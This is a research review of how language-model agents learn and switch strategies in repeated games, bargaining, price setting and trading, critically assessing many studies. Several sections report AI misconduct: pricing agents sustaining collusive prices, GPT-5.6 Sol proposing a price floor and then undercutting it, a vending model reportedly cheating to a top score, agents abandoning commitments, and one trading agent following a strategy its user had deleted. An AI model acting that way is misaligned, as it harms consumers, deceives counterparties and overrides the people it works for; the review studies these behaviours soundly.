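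There is another possible reason for the models' speed. The programs for the stronger models also learn what the moves they didn't make would have earned, so they can update several scores per round where the program for people updates one. Removing each part from a program in turn, and measuring how much worse it then predicts, would show which part matters more. (GPT OSS 120B's program also updates the other moves, but in a cruder way. When a move does better than expected, it lowers the scores of the other two, whatever they would have earned.)

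The programs for people, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT OSS 120B include a term for repeating the player's last move regardless of its payoff. Wang and colleagues also list this term for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the published code for that model contains only a bonus for changing moves.

Wang and colleagues caution that the programs' predictive accuracy supports them as hypotheses about how the players choose but does not establish the mechanisms. AlphaEvolve was instructed to produce models of human behaviour that draw on the scientific literature, so standard ideas such as value learning may recur partly because Gemini 2.5 Flash had learned them in training. The program for people also describes an average, so if only some people tracked what follows each move, it could easily miss them.

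The evolved programs predicted every group's moves better than a version of experience-weighted attraction did, but that version kept separate scores for each of the 81 possible combinations of both players' last two moves. In a 300-round game, each combination comes up fewer than four times on average, so a version with fewer combinations might have learned faster and fitted better.

### Opponents that anticipate the player

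*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (August 2026) uses two games in which players face bots that can reason about what the player expects. Aamir Sohail and colleagues collected 2,099 language model runs between August and October 2025, along with data from 251 people. They then tested which learning formula best predicted each group's choices.

In the first game, the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee earns by working when the employer inspects and by shirking when the employer doesn't. The agent plays the employee for 150 rounds against a bot employer that learns from the agent's past choices. An employee who picks between working and shirking at random, with equal odds, earns half the maximum on average whatever the bot does.

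Sohail and colleagues compared payoff learning, fictitious play and influence play, in which the player also considers how its own moves affect the opponent:

new chance of no inspection = old chance + η × (surprise at the employer's move) + κ × (employer's surprise at the player's move)

For example, if an influence player in the role of employee works when the employer expected shirking, the player then expects fewer inspections. With κ = 0, the formula becomes fictitious play with extra weight on recent rounds.

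Some agents had to predict the employer's move first, an approach taken from Akata and colleagues.

| Player | Best-fitting formula | Rounds with a changed choice | Share of maximum earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | Influence play | 70% | 56% |
| People | Influence play | 46% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | Influence play | 53% | 53% |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | Fictitious play | 39% | 50% |
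| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | Influence play | 22% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | Payoff learning | 4% | 37% |
| DeepSeek | Payoff learning | 0.4% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No learning formula | | 28% |

Payoff learning fitted two groups best, but neither seems to have learned much from payoffs. DeepSeek shirked in nearly every round and changed its choice less than once per game on average. Sohail and colleagues used the fitted payoff-learning formula to simulate DeepSeek agents, which worked in 66% of rounds, compared with 1.4% for the real ones. The formula fitted best only because the alternatives were even worse at describing an agent that rarely changes its choice.

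Every model earned more when it predicted first, but only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were worse than chance. Those two models probably earned more because they became harder for the bot to exploit. The change in best-fitting formula is partly built into the design. In this version the prediction determined the choice, so the models' choices would naturally look like those of an agent that predicts.

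Across the eight groups, those that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.735. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only eight averages, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.95. The correlation is 0.97 among the seven groups with a switching rate in the table, so the eighth, Gemini without the prediction step, must account for the lower figure. That group must have changed its choice in about a third of rounds to bring the correlation down to 0.735, yet it earned the least of the eight.

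Calling people's behavior "influence play" also overstates how well the formula fits them. On average, it gives their actual choices a probability of about 54%, almost the same as a formula in which each person works at a fixed rate and learns nothing. For GPT-5, the figures are about 57% for influence play and 53% for the fixed rate, so there is better evidence that GPT-5 reacted to the employer. However, GPT-5 changed its choice more often than simulated influence players did.

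### GPT-5 and deeper opponents

The second game was rock-paper-scissors against bots of three depths. A depth-0 bot follows its own habits. A depth-1 bot predicts that the player will follow habits and plays the move that beats the predicted one. A depth-2 bot predicts that the player will respond to the bot's habits, and plays the move that beats that response. The player always does best by reasoning one step further than the bot. For example, a depth-2 bot that has mostly played rock predicts paper and plays scissors, so the player should choose rock.

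GPT-5 scored higher than people and DeepSeek against bots of every depth. Its average score rose by about 0.06 points per round with each extra step of depth, while people's fell by 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23. GPT-5 also appeared to reason one step further than each bot, while people clearly did so only against the depth-0 bot.

In this game, the formula that best fitted people and DeepSeek has the player estimate how deeply the opponent reasons. A similar formula with a simpler updating rule fitted GPT-5 best. With the prediction step, fictitious play fitted DeepSeek best. Neither experience-weighted attraction nor any formula that learns only from received payoffs was the best fit for any group.

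These results don't show GPT-5 changing its approach when it meets a new opponent, because each run of a language model faced only one bot for 40 rounds. The researchers later combined three runs into one artificial participant, whereas people played all three bots in turn. The estimates of how many steps ahead a player was thinking are also uncertain. In almost half of the rounds, the fitted formula didn't clearly favour any one depth, and players who more often reasoned at the right depth did not score significantly higher.

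Unlike the human players, GPT-5 had a written list of the last ten rounds. This could matter more against deeper bots, because anticipating a depth-2 bot requires keeping track of what the bot has done and how it predicts the player will respond.

### A partner that changes strategy

A bot that changes its rule during the game tests adaptation more directly. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tried this in the prisoner's dilemma, but their paper contradicts itself about the result. In the abstract, they write that language models adapt within a few rounds, "rivaling or surpassing human adaptability". In the introduction, they write that the models are highly adaptable but also worse than people at adapting. Their figures for games in which the opponent changes strategy once favour the language model on every measure:

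| Player | Rounds to recover | Cooperation after the change | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.4 | 62% | 3.76 |
| Language model | 3.7 | 67% | 4.01 |

The figures therefore contradict the introduction. They also contradict a later statement by Singh and colleagues that people cooperated more in the long run.

But some of these figures can't be right. Against opponents that never change strategy, the model reportedly cooperated in 81% of rounds and earned 4.25 points per round. In this version of the game, a player earns at most 3 points for cooperating in a round and at most 5 for defecting, so the model could have averaged only about 3.4 even if every opponent had always cooperated.

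The comparison deserves little weight for other reasons too. It includes only ten people, yet Singh and colleagues state in the paper's checklist that they used no human subjects. They also don't name the model. Their measure of adaptation is doubtful as well. They describe recovery as a return to earlier levels of cooperation, but if the opponent has begun to defect in every round, the best response is to stop cooperating. An agent that quickly resumed cooperating would count as adaptable by this measure but earn nothing.

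So the experiment doesn't show whether people or language models adapt faster when an opponent changes strategy. Wang and colleagues' study doesn't either, because none of its bots switches rules partway through a game.

### Past payoffs or predictions

The better players probably predict their opponents. In both of Sohail and colleagues' games, formulas that represent the opponent fit GPT-5's choices better than payoff-learning formulas do. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 learn faster than people, and the programs that best describe them keep detailed records of what the opponent does next. This is consistent with Gemini-3-Flash's behavior in a mixed market, where it apparently predicted the other forecasters.

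But the evidence doesn't rule out a role for past payoffs. The program for GPT 5.1 explicitly combines the two:

value of a move = (1 − *w*) × score learned from payoffs + *w* × expected payoff against the predicted move

GPT 5.1 mostly predicts its opponent's moves if *w* is close to 1 and mostly repeats moves that have worked if *w* is close to 0. Wang and colleagues fitted *w* to the data but don't report its value. The scores learned from payoffs also include payoffs the model missed, and adding these up can lead to the same moves as predicting the opponent, as in the example with three rounds of rock.

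An experimenter could separate the two by reversing the rules halfway through the game, so that rock beats paper, paper beats scissors and scissors beats rock. Suppose the bot keeps cycling from rock to paper to scissors and has just played rock, so paper is likely to come next. The best reply is scissors before the reversal and rock after it. An agent that predicts the bot's moves could switch to rock in the first round under the new rules. An agent that relies on accumulated payoffs would keep playing scissors until enough losses had changed its scores, even if those scores included every missed payoff. Wang and colleagues multiplied all payoffs by ten in one variation, but that leaves the best move unchanged.

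If the agent does predict, it may not be switching strategies. An agent that always plays the best reply to its latest prediction can change its move every round while following the same rule. It would switch strategies only if it changed how it predicts, for example by starting to track what follows each move instead of overall frequencies. The evolved programs can't capture such a change because each one uses the same method in every round. Researchers could look for it by fitting separate programs to the early and late rounds of each game.

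## Repeated bargaining and price setting

Two language model agents that bargain with each other or compete on price may both adjust their strategies, whereas a bot keeps the same rule while an agent learns it. A strategy that worked against another agent in one round can therefore fail in the next because that agent has changed its own.

### How people learn when others are learning too

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses, in which case both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so the proposer should offer next to nothing. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, compared this game with two others in which similar reasoning predicts a similarly lopsided result. With experience, players approached the predicted result in the other two games but not in the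 ultimatum game.

Simple models of learning from received payoffs reproduced all three patterns. In the basic version, each payoff adds to the score of the strategy that earned it. If the players are dividing 10, a responder who accepts an offer of 1 adds only 1 to the score of accepting, so responders are slow to learn to accept low offers. A proposer adds nothing to the score of offering 1 when the responder refuses, but adds 6 to the score of offering 4 when the responder accepts. Proposers therefore give up low offers before responders have learned to accept them.

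In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1999), people chose how much their firms produced, and the price fell as total output rose. Some copied successful rivals when they had the information to do so, while others chose the most profitable response to what their rivals were producing. Markets became more competitive when people saw their rivals' outputs and profits, and less competitive when they knew more about demand and costs.

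Copying the most profitable firm can lower every firm's profits. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 100 minus their total output. At 25 units each, both earn 1,250. If one raises its output to 30, it earns 1,350 and the other earns 1,125. If the other then copies it, both earn 1,200. As Friedman, Huck and colleagues explain, the copier ignores the effect of its own output on the price, and in theory output keeps rising until profits reach zero.

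People don't always copy, however. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (1999) found players "rather reluctant to imitate" in a similar market, and *Evolving Rules* (2025) cites evidence that one person may use both imitation and more deliberate rules.

### Sharing resources over four rounds

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (May 2026), Yao, Zou and Hawkins had pairs of agents divide a common supply of resources. The agents ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini or Qwen 3.5 Flash, in all six possible pairings, and played 720 games of four rounds each.

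Each agent had three private projects. A project might turn five units of wood and three of gold into 15 points. In each round, the agents could send up to five messages each before submitting their purchases at the same time. If together they asked for more of any resource than was available, both earned nothing. Afterwards, each agent saw what the other had bought but not how many points the other had earned.

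Yao and colleagues measured the agents' strategies in the games where the projects stayed the same throughout:

| Behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|
| Repeated the allocation after a "win" | 51.5% |
| Changed the allocation after a "loss" | 84.3% |
| The larger reward moved to the other agent from one round to the next | 16.3% |
| The larger reward changed hands after every round of the game | 2.2% |

The pairs changed their allocation after 84.3% of losses and 48.5% of wins, so a loss raised the rate by only about 36 percentage points. The 84.3% by itself is weak evidence of win-stay, lose-shift, because a pair that changed after 84.3% of all rounds, whatever the result, would have the same rate after losses.

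The two categories also overlap. A win is any round in which the pair stayed within the supply, and a loss is any round in which it earned less than the highest possible joint reward. A round that stayed within the supply but fell short of the best result therefore counts as both. Other figures in the paper make it possible to separate the outcomes:

| Result of the previous round | Pair repeated its allocation |
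|---|---|
| Best possible joint reward | about 70% |
| Within the supply, but below the best | 29.2% |
| Over the supply | 0.6% |

(The 70% follows from the number of rounds of each kind and the overall repeat rates. Yao and colleagues also give 55.1% as the repeat rate after rounds within the supply, which should equal the 51.5% above but doesn't.)

The pairs' behaviour depended strongly on the previous result, but it is less clear that the agents were responding to their own success. An allocation that exceeds the supply will exceed it again if repeated, so any agent that understands the rules has to change it. And because agents couldn't see each other's rewards, an agent could earn its maximum reward in a round that counted as a loss.

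Pairs also changed their allocation more often when one agent couldn't remember earlier rounds. In half of the games, the program erased one agent's memory after every round. These pairs changed their allocation after 84% of the rounds that stayed within the supply but fell short of the best result, compared with 59% when both agents remembered. An agent can't respond to a loss it doesn't remember, so some of the apparent lose-shift behaviour was just the pair negotiating from scratch.

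Finally, these rates describe pairs of agents. If each agent independently repeated its purchase 84% of the time, the pair would repeat its allocation only about 70% of the time. A better measure would compare how often each agent changed its purchases after its own high and low rewards, in games where both agents remembered.

### Why pairs missed better agreements

Agents whose interests conflicted rarely took turns earning the larger reward. If a coin toss had decided who earned more in each round, the larger reward would have changed hands half the time, and after every round in 12.5% of games. In a third of the games, the projects were fully compatible, so the best result gave both agents the same reward and they had no need to take turns. But even if the larger reward never changed hands in those games, it changed hands only about 24% of the time in the others.

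Yao and colleagues used only scenarios in which every model could find the best allocation alone when given full information. Where interests conflicted most, exchanging messages raised pairs' earnings from 18% to 63% of the best joint reward.

Missing information explains part of the problem. When Yao and colleagues showed both agents all the projects, pairs of Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini earned 85.3% of the best joint reward, up from 79.6%, and equal splits that wasted reward nearly disappeared. But the share of rounds with the best possible result didn't improve (52.9% before, 50.0% after), and the pairs became about twice as likely to repeat an allocation they could have improved (23.1% before, 46.7% after). They apparently settled on a plan early and stopped looking for a better one.

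Agents also broke their agreements. A language model that labelled the transcripts found an abandoned commitment in 41.7% of the rounds in which purchases exceeded the supply. In some of these rounds, an agent proposed a split and then recalculated its purchase without referring to the proposal. Showing both agents all the projects hardly changed how often they abandoned commitments.

Some missed agreements may not have been mistakes, because each agent was instructed to maximise its own reward and the best joint result can leave one agent with very little. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate communication failures from rational self-interest. They also had no human pairs for comparison.

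### Concessions in bargaining

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) includes a ten-round ultimatum game played by 300 pairs of language model agents. The average offer fell from 40.0 out of 100 in the first round to 26.9 in the last. Refusals rose to 19.0% in round 7 and then fell to about 2%.

By the end, lower offers earned proposers more. An offer of 26.9 with a 2% chance of refusal leaves the proposer with about 72 on average, compared with at most 60 from an offer of 40. We would expect this if proposers tested lower offers and responders eventually gave in. The paper describes the pattern as consistent with repeated experiments on people, but it looks more like movement towards the near-zero offer, which Roth and Erev did not find in the ultimatum game. Averages can't show who learned what, so an experimenter would have to check whether individual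 proposers lowered their offers after an acceptance and raised them after a refusal.

In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people bargaining as buyers and sellers reliably settled near $230,000, the midpoint of the range both sides could accept. GPT-4o-mini sellers scored 0.71 on an index of concession rigidity, whether or not the two sides could argue for their offers. Human sellers scored about 0.65 to 0.72, so rigidity alone doesn't distinguish the model from people. A rigid seller may be following a fixed schedule, such as lowering its price by $5,000 a round. An experimenter could test this by replaying the negotiation with a buyer who concedes faster and checking whether the seller then concedes more slowly.

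Agents also use general-purpose rules where theory calls for a specific response. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that agents bargaining over a supply contract took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. They recognised the structure of the problem but relied on robust heuristics, and some kept haggling over the price after agreeing on the quantity.

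Making cautious offers can keep an agent from learning whether it could have asked for more. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with several language models. Both groups created about the same total gain from trade, but the models made more generous offers, which other models usually accepted, while people's offers were refused more often. An agent whose offers are nearly always accepted has little reason to change them.

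### Prices above the competitive level

In the best-known pricing experiment, from Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent received both firms' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 periods, along with plans and insights it had written for itself. It also received its costs, but no description of how demand worked, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

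Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4 agents with two prompts in a market where the firms had a cost of 1. The competitive price, at which neither firm could gain by changing its price alone, was 1.47. The monopoly price, which gives the two firms the highest total profit, was 1.92. The agents priced above the competitive level with both prompts. Prices averaged 1.69 when the prompt mentioned that lower prices usually sell more. They were clearly higher, and sometimes above the monopoly price, when the prompt instead repeated the goal of profitability.

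Results with more recent models vary. Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the profitability prompt, and found an average price of 1.79. Garra's *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profitability prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the other prompt, the average price was below the competitive one. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an explicit instruction not to collude lowered prices almost to cost. As in simulated stock trading, one sentence in the prompt can change prices substantially.

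The agents' plans also affected their prices. Fish and colleagues went back to an early period of finished runs, erased the agent's insights, and replaced its plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the next price by 0.039 on average, while a sentence about undercutting the rival lowered it by 0.038. The effects are small, but the market history was the same, so they came from the agent's written notes and not from different past profits.

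### Whether agents punish price cuts

A high price can last because each firm expects its rival to punish a cut. Fish and colleagues found that a GPT-4 agent tended to set lower prices after its rival had set lower prices. But an agent that maximizes only its current-period profit would also lower its price somewhat after a rival's cut.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, therefore copied running markets and forced one firm in the copy to cut its price by 10%. Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63. A rival that matches the cut also goes to 1.63, while one that only maximises its current profit goes to about 1.74. Of the nine language models they tested without further training, two responded more strongly to a cut than a firm maximising its current profit would. One of them, Qwen3-32B, did so even when its goal was only the current period's profit, so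 its response is not evidence of punishment. The other, GPT-5.2, matched the cut almost exactly but reached prices near the monopoly level in only two of eight runs. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its replies, but other models also wrote about them without retaliating.

An agent that always matches its rival's price is following one fixed rule, not switching strategies, and it may not be punishing the rival either. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), which is about older pricing programs, cites evidence that price wars can follow a price rise as well as a cut. Experimenters should therefore force price rises as well as cuts.

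### Prices that settle without a search

In September 2026, Lee (2026, *Who Leads and Who Collects*) ran markets with four firms, using the cheapest current model from each of four AI companies with reasoning off or at its minimum. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. In the table, "extra profit" is the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the firms captured. The extra profit and final prices come only from markets in which all four firms used the same model, while the other columns also include mixed markets.

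| Model | Average opening price | Average final price | Extra profit | Periods with a price change, after period 30 | Cut its price after a rival undercut it, after period 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.00 | 2.29 | 72% | 8% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.50 | 1.91 | 79% | 3% | 18% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 2.74 | 1.51 | 24% | 27% | 31% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.87 | 2.62 | −15% | 23% | 30% |

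Every Gemini firm opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50. In the first 30 periods, both models cut their prices about half the time after a rival undercut them. After that they mostly stopped reacting, so prices stayed at the level they had reached. GPT-5 nano never settled on a price. Its plans contained only a rule to stay near its rivals and no profit calculations. In 14 of its 20 runs, the price drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, where the firms earned very little.

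In four of the 20 Gemini markets, the price froze at 3.00. This was a high price but not a profitable one. In Lee's market, a firm's sales and profit are

sales<sub>*i*</sub> = exp((2 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)/0.25) / (1 + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp((2 − *p<sub>j</sub>*)/0.25))

profit<sub>*i*</sub> = (*p<sub>i</sub>* − 1) × sales<sub>*i*</sub>

These formulas, which the agents did not see, give the profit that a firm would have earned at other prices:

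| Its price | Price of the other three | Its profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3.10 | 3.00 | 0.024 |
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.034 |
| 2.90 | 3.00 | 0.048 |
| 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.487 |
| 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.200 |

A firm that tried a price of 2.00 for one period would have earned about 14 times as much. Even if the others had then copied it, all four firms would have earned almost six times as much as before. Yet the agents described the unchanging market as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

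Every Gemini firm experimented with its price, changing it at least once between periods 2 and 30. A firm that tried only a higher price would have earned less and had good reason to return to 3.00. It would then have been responding to recent success after searching far too narrowly, as in bandit tasks.

The other 16 Gemini markets ended near the monopoly profit, which looks more like successful learning. But in the early periods Gemini firms quickly moved their prices towards their cheapest rival's, so prices could have fallen into the profitable range without any agent comparing profits. In markets shared with DeepSeek, Gemini firms kept an average price of 1.85, while DeepSeek firms charged 1.79 and earned considerably more. As in Fish and colleagues' experiment, the agents saw rivals' prices but not rivals' profits, so neither experiment directly tests whether agents copy the most profitable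 firm, as some people do.

Changing the currency so that all costs and prices are multiplied by ten shouldn't affect how a firm's best price compares with its cost. When Tran and Yu did this with open models and their own prompt, the price relative to the competitive and monopoly levels changed in six of seven cases. These models seem to have anchored on particular numbers instead of finding the most profitable price.

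Even a high price that agents have learned from rewards can have different causes. Tran and Yu trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against one of two programmed rivals. Copies whose rival matched every price learned to keep their own prices high, while those whose rival often undercut them learned to match its cuts. When Tran and Yu paired copies of the same kind, both kinds of pair charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. Tran and Yu then forced one copy in each pair to cut its price by 10%. Copies trained against the matching rival did not respond, so the cut was profitable. Copies trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut, which made it unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

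That training changed the models' weights. To test for learning within a run, an experimenter could fix all prices for the first ten periods, at 1.50 in some markets and 3.00 in others, and then let the agents choose. Prices in the two groups should converge if the agents learn from profits, and stay apart if they just stick to their starting prices. The experimenter could also force one firm in a frozen market to charge 2.00 for a single period and show it the resulting profit. An agent that went straight back to 3.00 would be ignoring the much higher profit it had just seen.

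## Risks when many agents adapt to one another

When one agent in a shared market changes its strategy, it changes which strategies work for the others. When a few sellers adapt to one another in this way, prices can end up above the competitive level. When many agents do, the market could also become unstable, some agents could take advantage of others, and laboratory tests could be a poor guide to how deployed agents behave.

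### Switching at the same time

Copies of one model that read the same price history may all drop a rule in the same period. The price equation from the Amsterdam asset markets illustrates why this matters. Suppose six agents forecast 60, but outside buyers push the price to 65 and then 70 before leaving the market. If no agent reacts, the price returns to 60. An agent that switches to strong trend following forecasts 70 + 1.3 × 5 = 76.5. If one agent switches, the price is

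((5 × 60 + 76.5) / 6 + 3) / 1.05 = 62.6

and if all six do, it is

(76.5 + 3) / 1.05 = 75.7

If only one agent switches, its forecast for the next period misses by about 17 points, so it earns nothing and has good reason to go back to 60. If all six switch and keep following the trend, the next price is 82.0. The new rule then looks right because they switched together. Their forecast of 76.5 misses by only 5.5, whereas a forecast of 60 would have missed by 22.

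At the benchmark inertia of 0.9, the chance that six agents all reconsider their rule in a given period is one in a million if they do so independently, but one in ten if they always reconsider together.

Copies of some models act more alike than copies of others. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave three models the same recorded market situations at temperature 0.6 and required a trade each time. Over three repeats, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of 280 cases, and two Qwen3.7 models did so in roughly 90% to 95%. If a model favours one trade equally strongly in every case, six copies of Claude Fable 5 would all make the same trade about 42% of the time (0.65²), and six copies of either Qwen model would do so 1% of the time or less. Copies of a more consistent model are therefore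 more likely to make the same trade, although such a model is easier to test.

Barton and colleagues report how two fleets of trading agents behaved, both run by the company they work for. In the first fleet, 3,505 users each funded an account that a copy of Qwen3-235B used to trade 12 speculative cryptocurrencies with real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. This doesn't show that the agents had adopted the same rule, because agents that had always chased rising prices would have bought it too.

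Other signs of herding in this fleet are weaker than they look. Barton and colleagues count 3,878 occasions when at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes, but the fleet averaged about 100 transactions every ten minutes, so some of these would have happened by chance. The average overlap between accounts' holdings also rose from 0.30 to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the tournament periodically eliminated the weakest token, which left the accounts with fewer tokens to choose from. And 93% of trades fell in five-minute periods with both buying and selling, so copies of the same model often took opposite sides.

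There is experimental evidence that copies can make the same choice, and observational evidence of crowding in a deployed fleet. The risk that many agents switch *rules* together after a loss is still theoretical.

### Keeping a routine after conditions change

An agent that doesn't switch can keep losing money after its market has changed. In experiments, for example, the Gemini firms kept their price at 3.00 when 2.00 would have earned far more. In *Can Large Language Models Trade*, Lopez-Lira found that agents in a simulated stock market followed their instructions even when this led to losses.

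Barton and colleagues collected observational data from their second fleet of agents, which traded from June to August 2026, mostly with play money at live prices. The agents' median leverage (the size of a position relative to the money backing it) was 5.0 in both calm and volatile markets, although volatility in the most volatile sixth of positions was 5.7 times that in the calmest sixth. Each step up in the user's risk setting, on a scale from 1 to 5, raised leverage by about 0.4. No other measured factor, including recent profits and losses, had a comparable effect. One agent opened 31 of 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later.

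Users chose the settings and often wrote the strategy, so some agents that kept to them after a loss were doing what their users had asked. The deleted strategy is a clearer failure, but it happened to only one agent.

Agents that never switch can also destabilise a market. Suppose all six agents in the earlier illustration keep following the trend. The price peaks at about 123 ten periods after it was 70, then starts to fall. In the first period after the peak, the trend forecast misses by 5.5, while a forecast equal to the last known price would have missed by 1.8. If the agents then switch to that simpler rule, the price is still about 105 six periods later, compared with 18 if they keep following the trend. Switching based on recent success helps here, even though all six agents switch at once. But if they all went straight back to forecasting 60, the price would halve in a single period.

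Agents can also switch too late. In a test on past market data, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found that agents sold near the bottom of the 2020 crash and bought back late. For example, an agent that sells at 70 and buys back at 90 ends up with 22% fewer shares, so it would have done better to keep its old strategy. A simple trend-following rule earned more than any of the agents in that test.

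### Leading an agent through its payoffs

A rival that knows how an agent responds to payoffs can use those payoffs to steer it. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player follows win-stay, lose-shift. A rival can deliberately lose a round with a small stake, knowing that the player will repeat its winning move, and then beat that move when the stake is large.

The experimental evidence comes from small games. Bots that learned from a player's moves held GPT OSS 120B below chance in rock-paper-scissors, but not stronger models such as GPT 5.1. Bots of this kind also held Gemini 2.0 Flash well below chance in the inspection game.

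An agent can also exploit its competitors' trust in an agreement, which doesn't require knowing how they learn from profits. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year and let them email each other. All three bought drinks at $1.50. According to Reece (2026), who recaps TechCrunch's account, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller. Claude Opus 5 still finished with the highest average balance.

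Exploiting agents through their payoffs remains theoretical in real markets, but Barton and colleagues' second fleet had a weakness that a rival could use. Its agents saw a list of the three assets that had risen most. Assets ranked third attracted 1.75 times as many purchases as those ranked fourth, which were in a similar market state but unlisted. A trader who pushed an asset from fourth to third place could draw in buyers and sell to them.

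### Tests that don't carry over

A developer who tests an agent only among its own copies may not see how it behaves among others. In experiments, Gemini-3-Flash always forecast 60 among its copies but followed the trend among five Qwen3-14B agents. A secondary source, Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, reports similar evidence from vending machine tests, where misbehaviour was more pronounced when several models competed than when one ran a business alone.

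A test on past prices leaves out other agents. Suppose an agent sells after a 2% fall and does well in such a test. The recorded prices are the same whether one agent sells or a thousand do, so the result doesn't show what would happen if many users deployed that agent. Most of the second fleet's trades have the same limitation, because the program filled play-money orders at the market price regardless of their size.

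### Agents with real money

The best-known public trial is Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 began in October 2025. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) describes how the trial gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts with no human intervention. When the first season ended on 3 November, Qwen3 Max had made about $2,200 and DeepSeek about $500, and the other four had lost money, according to Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*. Gemini made 238 trades and Claude 38. Nof1 found that trading costs dominated the early results because agents traded too often and took small gains that fees wiped out.

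A model that responded to its own results might have started trading less, but season totals can't show whether any did. Each model also had only one account, with no second account in the same market whose losses were hidden from the agent, so even a clear change in trading could have been a response to prices. In *Zero alpha*, Ross simulated random trading and found that none of the models had done noticeably better than that.

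The University of Hong Kong later ran a six-week live test that also let the models choose their own strategies. Qwen again did best, with a return of nearly 10%, but DeepSeek, second in Alpha Arena, came last with a loss of 15.1%. The model versions and markets differed, so this doesn't prove that the rankings are just luck, but one account per model is too few to judge skill. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* likewise found that a single year-long run wasn't enough to distinguish most models.

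In Anthropic's trial of a real shop, the change after losses was clearer, but the agent didn't make it alone. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how a version of Claude lost money running a small shop in the company's office in the first phase, and how employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The shop became profitable in the second phase, although human manipulation was still a problem. By then, Anthropic had given the agent newer models and better tools, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

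Simulated businesses are easier to repeat than real ones, but the samples are still small. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs tests how a model runs a business alone, and each model's score is an average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Replaying a run from a bad month onward with altered accounts would test whether the agent responds to losses.

### What financial authorities say

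Financial authorities treat correlated behaviour mainly as a future risk. The Bank of England's April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that advanced AI trading could lead firms to hold increasingly similar positions and act alike under stress, amplifying shocks. In the June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, repeated the concern about agents that respond alike to the same triggers. Breeden added that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

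The Bank of England is more concerned about control in its latest assessment. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, states that recent incidents illustrate how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of interacting agents. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It also notes that many automated decisions could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments even if every agent works as intended.

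Business Quarter also gives figures from an October survey of British financial firms:

| Most relevant feature of the agents | Firms reporting them |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Have conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Have broad autonomy | 2% |

These are shares of firms, not of trading. If the 2% included a few very large traders, their agents could still move a market.

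Adrian (2026), of the International Monetary Fund, points out that AI lets institutions launch strategies faster and withdraw them faster when they perform badly. This kind of strategy switching could speed up markets even if the agents themselves never switch, because people may be making the decisions.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, published 12 sound practices for AI in October 2026. Lai (2026), in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, describes them as a way to help individual institutions manage AI's risks. Managing risk well within each firm is useful, but a firm that tests only its own agents can't detect when agents at different firms switch strategies together.

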